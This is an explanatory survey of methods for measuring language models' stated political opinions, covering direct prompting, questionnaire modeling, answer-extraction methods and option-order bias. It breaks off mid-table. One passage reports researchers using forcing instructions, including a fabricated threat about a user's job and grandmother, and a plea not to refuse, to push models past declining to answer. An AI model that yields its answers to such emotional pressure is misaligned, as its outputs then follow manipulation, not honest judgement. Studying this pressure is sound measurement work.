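# Measuring the Stated Opinions of Language Models: Questionnaires Compared with Direct Questions

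## What is measured, and the three ways of asking

A language model's *stated opinion* is its answer to a question about attitudes or values, whether or not any belief lies behind it. One such question is whether it agrees with the statement "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures", which candidates for the Swiss parliament rated in 2023. A researcher can put this statement to a model in three ways, and the results can differ because the three ways measure slightly different things.

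The simplest way is *direct prompting*, also known as zero-shot prompting, which means asking one question in a fresh context with no answered examples before it. A model's context is all the text it has to work from, including the earlier turns of a conversation. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt made up of an instruction to respond with "yes" or "no", the statement, and the words "Your response:", in that order.

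The researcher can instead give the model the whole questionnaire that contains the statement. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for such surveys, distinguishes three modes of presentation. In *single-item* presentation, each question gets its own context, which amounts to repeating direct prompting for each question. In *battery* presentation, one prompt contains all the questions and the model answers them in one response. In *sequential* presentation, the researcher asks the questions one at a time in a single conversation, so the model's earlier replies stay in its context. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a template for this, in which the third question appears below the first two, which are shown with their options and the model's answers. The model's answer about the retirement age can then affect its answer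 about state security.

Haller and colleagues introduced the remaining procedure, *Questionnaire Modeling* (QM), in which the model predicts an elected politician's answer instead of giving its own. The prompt begins with sixty other questions from the Swiss questionnaire, each followed by that politician's answer, such as yes to a higher retirement age or no to more subsidies for health insurance premiums. These answered questions are the *in-context examples*. The statement about state security comes last, as the *target question*, and the model has to supply the politician's answer. The researchers repeat this for every politician in the sample and average the predictions.

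People want such measurements because so many voters now take political questions to chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys that put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on how the pollster asked. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that some chatbots recommend candidates. The project's own audit of 160 ChatGPT users, just before the 2026 midterm elections, found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit did find a partisan slant, but it seemed to lie in what the answers emphasized, which a user is unlikely to notice in a single conversation. Developers need the measurements too. Haller and colleagues point out that without a reliable way to quantify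 a bias, nobody can tell whether it needs correcting or whether a correction worked.

### Reading an answer off a model

However the question is asked, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at one it picks each token at random with the probability the model assigned it.

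For a closed question, the researcher can read the *next-token probabilities* directly instead of having the model write an answer. Haller and colleagues added up the probabilities of "yes" in its various spellings among the ten most probable tokens, did the same for "no", and calculated the share of "yes" in the total. A share of 70% means that when the model answers with one of the two words, it would pick "yes" about seven times in ten. It is easy to misread this as fairly strong agreement.

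Kreutner and colleagues describe two alternatives to reading probabilities. Restricted generation makes the model write one of the permitted options, or a percentage for each of them. Open generation lets the model write freely, and a second step sorts the text into a category. These choices can affect the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to models in three languages and found different results when the models reasoned before answering, and also when the software sampled tokens instead of taking the most probable one.

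A *base model* has learned only to continue text, and the text that follows a question is often not an answer. An *instruction-tuned model* is the same model after further training to follow instructions. When Haller and colleagues put their questions directly to base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo (open models from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, both released in 2024), "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most probable next tokens. Including sixty answered questions in the prompt solves this problem by giving the model a clear pattern to continue. This is a large part of why QM appeals to anyone comparing a model before and after instruction tuning.

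Questionnaires also differ in their answer scales. The Swiss candidates answered policy questions on a four-point scale ("yes", "rather yes", "rather no", "no") and rated the attitude statements on a seven-point scale. Haller and colleagues reduced both scales to yes or no and dropped the neutral answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) kept the four points and scored them 100, 75, 25 and 0, which preserves the difference between "yes" and "rather yes" that Haller and colleagues' coding removes. Personality inventories commonly use five points and include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait, so that respondents who agree with everything can be detected. Such checks matter for models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) used a 300-item inventory of this type and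 reached the conclusion stated in its title.

### Default answers, simulated answers and prediction errors

Writers on this subject use the word "bias" for at least two different things, and it helps to keep three quantities apart.

A model's *default answer* is the one it gives when the prompt contains the question but no hint of who should be answering. Its *simulated answer* is the one it gives when the prompt describes a person. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of describing the person: an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, a short biography in free text, and an instruction to pretend to be, for instance, a Democrat. *Prediction error* is the gap between the answers the model predicts real people gave and their actual answers, so it exists only where there are real people to compare with.

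QM measures prediction error. Its *bias score* is the model's average predicted share of "yes" answers minus the actual share among the human respondents. Two related measures are *personalization accuracy*, the share of respondents whose answer the model gets right, and *bias variability*, how much the bias score changes when the researcher paraphrases the target question. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the same kind of quantity more simply. Its prompt describes a group and asks the model to estimate what percentage of that group chose each option in a real survey.

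Suppose that 55 of 100 politicians agree with the statement about state security, and that a model's predictions for them average 55% "yes". Its bias score is zero, but the same model might answer "no" when asked directly and "yes" when told to play a retired police chief. These results don't contradict each other. Haller and colleagues note that the low bias scores of their large models do not rule out a lean when the context is empty. A nonzero score does not necessarily reflect an attitude to state security either, because a model can overestimate agreement among Swiss politicians when it has too little information about Swiss politics.

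Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. A pollster who hopes to save money by using simulated respondents needs small prediction errors and has no use for the default answer. Someone auditing a chatbot would naturally start with the default answer, but users may see a different one. In the audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation when its memory of earlier conversations was switched on. A test in a fresh context would not detect this small shift.

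### Stability and interpretability

Whether these numbers are useful depends on their stability and interpretability. *Stability* is how little a result changes when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as using a synonym or reordering the options. *Interpretability* is how clearly an output can be read as an answer to the question, and a score as a position on the issue.

Neither implies the other. A model that outputs "no" to everything is perfectly stable. In Haller and colleagues' QM experiment, the base version of OLMo 7B predicted "no" all 1,222 times across seven attitude statements when given the full set of in-context examples, though the pattern broke with fewer examples. Disagreeing that punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them is a liberal view, while disagreeing that the environment needs stronger protection even at the expense of growth is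 a conservative one. A model that does both, and would do the same for any statement, has expressed no view. It has *label bias*, a preference for an answer label or position whatever the question says. Conversely, a model under direct prompting sometimes answers one wording with a clear "yes" and a paraphrase with an equally clear "no", so each output is easy to read but there is no stable result to report.

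The distinction resembles an old one in psychometrics between reliability, which is consistency over repeated measurement, and validity, which is whether the instrument measures what its users claim. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) applies the psychometric distinction to survey questions for models. Reliability is easier to test because, as *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) observes, a researcher can sample a model as often as she likes. Validity is harder. Economists can check what people say they would pay against what they do pay, but a model makes no payments to compare with its answers. This partly explains why the literature covers the stability of models' answers much more than their meaning.

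### The questionnaires and their first uses

Barmettler traces the finding that models lean left to a 2022 study of GPT-2, but studies of models' politics became common after ChatGPT's release. Much of the early work used the *Political Compass Test* (PCT), a website online since about 2001. The test has 62 propositions on six topics, including the economy, religion and sex. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and a weighted sum of their choices places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) searched the literature in February 2024 and found twelve studies that had given the test to a language model, the earliest from January 2023. All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5, and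 only three tested any open model. The test is still in use. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave it to GPT-5.2 and four other models in English, Spanish and French, and all five came out on the economic left in every language.

The site does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random answer sheets and fitting a linear model to the returned coordinates. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one affects neither. Each axis runs from −10 to +10. Changing the answer to an economic item from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social item, so a few erratic answers distort the economic score more. Random answers would give the economic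 score a standard deviation of about 2 points and the social score one of about 1.2.

The centre of the compass is also less informative than it looks. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that it marks the average view of any actual public. If researchers shuffle the answer options and average the results, a model that guesses, or that always takes the first option listed, ends up at the centre too. A model that always chooses "agree" can drift towards an edge, because the wording of the propositions gives agreement a political meaning. So a score near the middle may come from moderate views or from noise, and researchers cannot tell which from the coordinates alone.

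Santurkar and colleagues gave the field something the PCT lacks, a human population to compare with. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from fifteen polls by the Pew Research Center, along with the answers of thousands of Americans, whom the researchers sorted into 60 demographic groups. They put the questions one at a time to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded, and read the next-token probabilities of the answer letters. (They were careful to add that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved in making them.) For each question they compared the model's distribution over the $N$ answer options, $D_m$, with the human one, $D_h$:

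$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W(D_m, D_h)}{N-1}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away and a model that answers "not at all" is three steps away, so the first model scores higher. A model's score is the average over questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

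Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the US public than any of the nine models was. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback best matched liberal, educated and well-off respondents, while the base models best matched moderates and people with lower incomes. Describing a group in the prompt made most models match that group slightly better, but the disparities between groups remained.

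In the scores behind the liberal shift, OpenAI's small base model ada scored 0.822 with moderates and 0.798 with liberals, while the feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.705 and 0.721. Liberals were the best match for text-davinci-003, yet it matched them worse than ada did, probably because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. If a public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four options, a model that is certain of the most popular option scores 0.67. A model that spreads its probability evenly, as one that had not understood the question might, scores 0.83. A model can therefore score high on this measure because it has no answer, just as it can land at the centre of the compass for that reason.

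*Smartvote*, the source of the statement about state security, supplies a different kind of human answer. It is a Swiss voting advice application. Candidates and voters fill in the same questionnaire before an election, and the site ranks the candidates by how closely their answers match the voter's. According to smartvote's *Questionnaire*, its staff draw up 45 to 75 questions afresh for each election, so the topics are current, unlike those of the PCT. About 85% of candidates took part in the 2023 national elections and roughly one voter in five used the site, according to smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*. The long version of the questionnaire that year had 75 questions: 60 on policy, 7 on attitudes and 8 on the federal budget. Smartvote is attractive to researchers because each politician's answers are public. QM requires these answers, and Haller and colleagues used those of 192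 candidates who won seats.

The questionnaire can also be used to test a model directly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) gave ChatGPT the short version, told it to reply only with one of the four permitted answers, and used the site to match its answers to candidates. Seven of the twelve closest candidates belonged to the Green Liberals, a centrist party, or to their youth wing. This result is based on thirty questions, each asked in a single wording at temperature zero.

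## Asking one question at a time

Asking each question once, in one wording, takes about as little compute as any measurement of a model's politics can, whereas QM needs 192 long prompts, one per politician, to score a single target question. An empty context also contains nothing that could prime the answer. Priming is a concern in longer prompts. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* found that models' personality scores shifted when a prompt held ten questions instead of one.

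The better argument for direct questions is that they test a chat model's default positions. Röttger and colleagues, who mostly criticize the method, concede that developers train chat models towards particular defaults, so it makes some sense to ask what they are. An empty context is arguably as close to those defaults as a tester can get. The argument doesn't cover base models, which have had no such training and can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. Even for chat models, it is weaker than it looks, because hardly any users send a bare survey item with four answer options.

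### Getting a model to choose

A direct prompt can have four parts: a request for an opinion, the statement, the answer options, and an instruction to pick one. In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues varied these parts on the 62 propositions of the PCT, using up to ten chat models, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the numbers are out of date, but anyone running such a test today faces the same choices about the prompt.

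The researchers first showed the models the options without telling them to choose one. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth GPT model did so once. Llama 2 13B picked one 45% of the time, and a version of Mistral 7B, the most compliant model, did so 76% of the time. Two of the researchers read a hundred of the invalid answers, and 95 of them included a disclaimer about being unable to hold opinions. Sixty-three gave arguments for both sides, a response the PCT has no option for. Another 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused outright.

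Ten of the twelve earlier PCT studies dealt with this by forcing a choice. Röttger and colleagues tried four forcing instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 81% of the time under these instructions, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that mentioned dire consequences. A forced score therefore depends partly on how a model reacts to the wording of the instruction. It also records a choice the model would not have made by default, which weakens the main reason for asking directly.

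The researchers then removed the answer options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and matched human readers on at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 shifted from mostly agreeing when given options to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23, while neither model shifted the other way on any proposition.

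Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions. If every reversal runs from agreement to disagreement, though, the format itself may favour one answer, and the direction of the apparent political shift would then depend on how the propositions are worded. In the sample of 200, human readers marked 79% of the free texts as disagreement. Newer benchmarks build in the comparison. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks the model five direct questions about each politician's social media post and also has it reply to the post and comment on it.

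Smaller changes of format also affect models' answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions like "Is the weather good or bad?" with yes/no versions like "Is the weather good?" and found that the yes/no form significantly changed the answers across tasks and languages.

How researchers handle the answers that still don't fit can decide the result. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave 62 World Values Survey questions to nine instruction-tuned models, mostly small open ones from 2023 and 2024. With a forcing instruction, 96% of the replies contained a valid option. But "don't know" was one of the options, and when the researchers counted it together with the invalid replies, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B often failed to take a position more than 30% of the time.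 On questions about elections, Qwen took no position in 91% of cases, even with the original wording. A researcher who dropped the non-answers would be describing Qwen's view of elections from the remaining 9%, so a score means little without the non-response rate.

### Ways of extracting the answer, and what each discards

Reading next-token probabilities shows how close the runner-up came, so it seems the most exact method, but a step called renormalization can hide how unlikely the model was to choose any option. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter, and the model assigns 2% to "A", 1% to "B" and the remaining 97% to words that would begin a sentence about having no opinions. The usual calculation discards the 97% and gives a two-to-one preference for A. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* used this calculation throughout, which produces a full set of answers even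 for base models that would rarely write a valid option themselves. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, and for most questions none of them was an option letter until the researchers added an instruction to respond with a single letter.

Restricted generation always produces an answer, which hides the difference between a firm view, a random choice and a refusal. Free text preserves these differences until the responses are classified, but it takes far more computing time.

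Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants of these methods on ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, collecting 32 million responses. Their prompts described real American and German survey respondents and asked the model to predict their answers, so the accuracy figures concern simulated answers. They also ran a check that is relevant to any closed question, measuring whether the answer stayed the same when they wrote the options out in full or labelled them A, B, C, and when they listed them forwards or backwards. The figures below are Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

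| Method | How it gets the answer | Kappa, 7–8B models | Kappa, 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Reads the probabilities of the options at the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | The model writes one permitted option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
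| Restricted reasoning | The model writes its reasoning, then one permitted option | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | The model writes a percentage for every option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Free text, which the same model then sorts into an option | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Free text, which the same model then turns into percentages | 0.45 | 0.69 |

First-token probabilities, the method behind much of the early work, did badly here even in the larger models. This may be partly because the answer often doesn't appear in the first token. Ahnert and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wang and others in which the most probable first token frequently contradicted the text the model then wrote. Restricted choice also predicted individual respondents' votes better than first-token probabilities did, by 0.15 to 0.24 on an accuracy measure that runs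 from 0 to 1. But on the one dataset of graded attitude questions, no method gained more than about 0.05, so this advantage may not carry over to opinion questions.

It is less clear whether the model should reason before it answers. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit. However, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put open-ended versions of OpinionQA questions to three small models and found that reasoning reduced the number of unusable answers. They fell from 41 to 10 out of 3,160 for Llama 8B and from 123 to 69 for Gemma 12B.

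Libovický compared bare scores with reasoned answers on 143 World Values Survey questions, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All the questions shared one conversation, so this was not strictly single-item presentation. The distance between a model and a country was the squared difference between their average answers, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When Mistral 7B reasoned first and the software always took the most probable token, the model's distance from the American public was 0.188, greater than the distance between Germany and Iran. When the software sampled tokens instead, the distance was 0.022, roughly that between Western countries.

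Sampling brought all four models closer to the American averages, with or without reasoning. Combining reasoning with sampling helped three models but doubled the distance for EuroLLM. Libovický estimates that a stable result needs about a hundred samples per question, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

### Changing the words

Röttger and colleagues also tested how much results depend on the wording of the request that introduces the statement. They wrote ten versions, such as "What is your opinion on…" and "State your opinion on…", and kept everything else fixed. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the compass when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. These points are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout,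 but their answers to single propositions were less stable. GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

Other experiments from the same period found similar instability, some of it fairly mild. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56% of 249 World Values Survey questions. Yet on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbours, so many of the inconsistencies were probably shifts of one step along the scale. *Yes, no, maybe?* (2024), by Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, criticised most studies for testing stability only on a small scale. Haller and colleagues later used fifty paraphrases per question when they compared direct prompting with QM.

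Paraphrases alone cannot reveal whether a model agrees with everything. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, therefore also used statements that should reverse the answer. They took 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries and gave each one three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite worded without "not". They put these to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six instructions, each with its answer labels in both orders, and drew thirty responses to every prompt. They counted a statement as reliable for a model only if the model's position stayed consistent across all the tests.

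Larger models gave reliable answers to more statements. These answers leaned left on the environment, welfare and social freedoms, but they also favoured law and order and showed no consistent position on migration or foreign policy. A single left–right score would have hidden this mixture. However, the method describes a model only on the issues where its answers are reliable.

How consistently models answer also seems to depend on what the questions are about. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions under several paraphrased instructions. Smaller models sometimes switched sides, but GPT-3.5, which was erratic on the PCT, was highly stable. The overall ideological pattern held under every wording. Perhaps a concrete motion is less open to interpretation than a maxim like "the freer the market,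 the freer the people", although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Rupprecht and colleagues made the broadest set of changes. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times under each change, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The table shows, for four of the changes, the percentage of the 62 questions on which a model's distribution of answers stayed exactly the same. For the plea in the last column, they told the model that the question was very important to the user's research and that it had better not refuse.

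| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option added or removed | Plea added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 76 | 55 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 73 | 60 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 39 | 27 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 11 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 68 | 81 | 53 | 74 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 53 | 81 | 45 | 79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 48 | 45 | 50 |
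| Yi 1.5 6B | 47 | 68 | 55 | 52 |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. That is broadly true within the Llama family, but Mistral 7B did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it did better on reversed options than a Llama model ten times its size. The measure also penalizes models that answer with some randomness. If a model picks one option 60% of the time and another 40%, two sets of 25 repetitions of the same prompt would give exactly the same split only about one time in nine. The smallest models were the noisiest, so their very low scores reflect ordinary noise as well as sensitivity to the prompt.

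Among the changes not in the table, paraphrasing the whole question made most models' answers less stable than swapping in synonyms did. Paraphrasing it and reversing the options together made answers the least stable for every model except Phi-3.5 mini. Answers on ten-point scales were less stable than answers on four-point scales.

### Option order and labels

Label bias is the best-documented fault of closed questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested for it with 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every year. The researchers put each question to each model with its answers in many different orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. A model that attends only to content should then end up choosing "A" as often as any other letter. For a question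 with $k$ options, they defined

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

so a model that always chooses "A" on a two-option question scores 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not remove it.

When the researchers averaged over the orders of the options to cancel this bias, the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the options on every question. They did this both on the question about sex, where Americans also split about evenly, and on the question about having given birth in the past year, where nearly all Americans answer "no". Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but they too were closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American answers, but it was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6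 of the 25 questions.

The researchers got much the same result when they gave open models thousands of opinion questions, including the Pew questions in OpinionQA. The even spread therefore doesn't arise only from questions about sex and childbirth, which don't apply to a model. A model that spreads its probability evenly will seem to share the opinions of whichever group is most divided. This may explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that their base models best matched moderates and people with lower incomes, the groups whose answers were closest to an even spread.

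Models can be biased toward an option's letter or its position. When the researchers shuffled the letters as well as the answers, the letter usually mattered more, especially in small models. They suspected that models favour "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences, and when they relabelled option B as "I", small models began choosing "I". Using less common letters such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the letter bias but increased the position bias, so changing the letters does not solve the problem.

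Rupprecht and colleagues found that moving an option from first place to last made all nine of their models choose it more often, by 5% in the least affected model and more than twentyfold in Llama 3.1 8B. Each answer kept its number when they reversed the lists, so the experiment isolated the effect of position. The result is consistent with the A-bias, because a model can prefer both the letter A and the last place.

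Suppose a model has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If position had no effect, it would choose them 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% of the time, respectively. Now suppose that it picks whichever option is listed last in 40% of its replies, and answers the rest as if position had no effect. The table gives the percentages a researcher would see.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree | Total agreeing |
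|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull towards the last option | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| "Strongly agree" listed last | 6 | 12 | 36 | 46 | 82 |
| "Strongly disagree" listed last | 46 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Average of the two orders | 26 | 12 | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 16 | 22 | 46 | 16 | 62 |

With either order alone, the model's most frequent answer is an extreme one, and the layout determines which extreme. Averaging the two orders removes the push to one side and makes "agree" the most common answer again. But it leaves 26% of answers at each end instead of the correct 10%, so a model with mild and fairly settled opinions looks polarized. Averaging all 24 orders spreads the spurious answers over the whole scale, which is how a strong bias turns into the even spread found in the base models. Neither average recovers the correct 70% for "agree", because 40% of the replies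 contain no information about the question and averaging can only balance them out.

Reporting the results for each order separately is more informative than averaging them, because the difference measures the strength of the pull toward the last option. The share of "strongly agree" drops from 46% to 6% when that option moves from last place to first, a difference of 40 points. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the scales shown to a small Phi-3 model shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simple model above, that would mean one reply in five went to the last option regardless of content.

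Reversing the options and averaging the results also doesn't remove a model's preference for the number 4 if "strongly agree" is numbered 4 in both orders. The software by Kreutner and colleagues can address this by changing the labels as well as the order, and some researchers go further and average over hundreds of prompt variations.

Averages can also make a test look more stable than its items are. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single fixed order of options on a social-bias test changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points compared with a balanced design, but on 7.8% of the items, the position of the options alone determined whether the model answered or abstained. Anyone quoting a model's answer to a single question needs the item-level figure.

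### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models still have these biases, although the biases are less uniform. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) had models choose among labels that the prompt described as meaningless, fifty times for each combination of model version, task and set of labels. The choices were significantly uneven in 743 of 1,053 combinations. When given four arbitrary identifiers, Grok 3 always chose the first one listed.

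Labels matter most when the options are meaningless, because the model has no content to base its choice on. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found much weaker effects on questions with content. It asked recent models each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options flipped, and all 33 answers were identical in 83% of model-question pairs. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the last option by as much as 23 percentage points in yes/no questions and the first by 16 points when it restated its view freely. Researchers still disagree about whether such biases depend mainly on an option's label or its position. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that shuffling the options is the only workable remedy when a company's interface returns text without probabilities.

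The most detailed test of current models is by Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who made 1.35 million single-question calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The questions concerned twenty moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Huang's starting point is that a "yes" can have several causes. The model may favour the action, or the word "yes", or the option printed first, or affirming whatever the question proposes. To separate them, Huang asked both whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model sides with the action when that requires a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when it requires a "no". Then

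$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ is the model's stance and $b$ is the bias. A model that always says "no" has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. Repeating the questions with "no" printed first then splits $b$ into a part due to the word and a part due to position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close to that extreme, with a bias of −0.91. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of it and the preference for the last-printed option for 0.21, so a single yes/no question to that model reveals very little about its moral views. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed nearly free of bias, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order too, Luna showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The yes/no test had missed this, perhaps because a bias towards the word "no" cancelled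 it out. The usual safeguard of asking a question both ways and comparing the answers can therefore miss a large bias.

Huang also found that the biases show mainly where a model is close to undecided, and fitted a curve to describe this:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\theta$ is the model's stance, which Huang measured separately with rating scales. The term $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes. Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. For an undecided model, with $\theta = 0$, the two forms of the question give 88% and 12%. For a model with a firm stance of 0.8, both give over 99%. Low bias on questions where the model has a firm stance is therefore not evidence of low bias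 on contested ones. The constant 40% pull in the worked example is also a simplification, and a correction estimated on one set of questions may not fit another.

Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others. It cut Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the answer word in place. At low settings, the models often did no reasoning. Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99% of its calls, so a study that reports only the setting may imply that a model reasoned when it did not.

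Free text worked best. Huang had the models state in their own words what they would do, and had a second model record the decision. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses, and recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. The resulting positions also correlated well with the rating scales (median 0.87). The models evaded far less than models did in 2024, but a dilemma with two courses of action invites a decision. A question about taxes leaves more room to set out both sides, and Huang did not test how often the same models would take a position on such questions.

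## Giving the model the whole questionnaire

Asking the 75 questions of the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire separately takes 75 prompts, each repeating the instructions, while asking them as a battery takes only one. A battery is also closer to how people answer a questionnaire, since they work through it in order and remember at least some of their earlier answers. But a model's answer to any one question can then depend on all the others, which can change the results considerably.

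### What the other questions add

The model's own earlier answers have the most direct influence. Even in a battery, the model writes its answers one after another, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 120-item personality test as one conversation and varied how many of its most recent answers stayed in the context. The more they kept, the closer its answers came to those it gave with the full conversation. They concluded that the model's own answers work as in-context examples, showing it how to respond. In QM these examples come from a real person, whereas here a random choice on question 1 can become the example for question 2.

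A list of questions also reveals what the researcher is testing. The statement "Worry about things" could come from almost anywhere, but next to "Love to daydream" and "Do not like poetry", it clearly comes from a personality test. Models' training data presumably contain plenty of text about such tests and which scores people admire.

### Simulated voters

Kreutner and colleagues compared single items, sequential questions and batteries by having models simulate 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each prompt described one respondent by age, race, income, party, ideology and a few other details. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how warmly that person felt towards 16 groups, such as Christians, liberals, or gays and lesbians. The study ran every prompt three times on each of ten instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025, producing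 10.8 million answers.

They scored the answers in two ways. Individual error is the average gap between the rating a model predicted for a person and the rating that person gave. Group distance is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual ratings within a group, such as moderate Hispanic women. It is measured in points on the 100-point scale.

The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose the two people in a group gave ratings of 20 and 80. A model that predicts 50 for both has an individual error of 30 and a group distance of 30. A model that predicts 80 for the first person and 20 for the second has an individual error of 60, but its group distance is zero because the predicted ratings for the group are still 20 and 80.

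The table gives the group distances, where lower is better.

| Model | Single-item | Sequential | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
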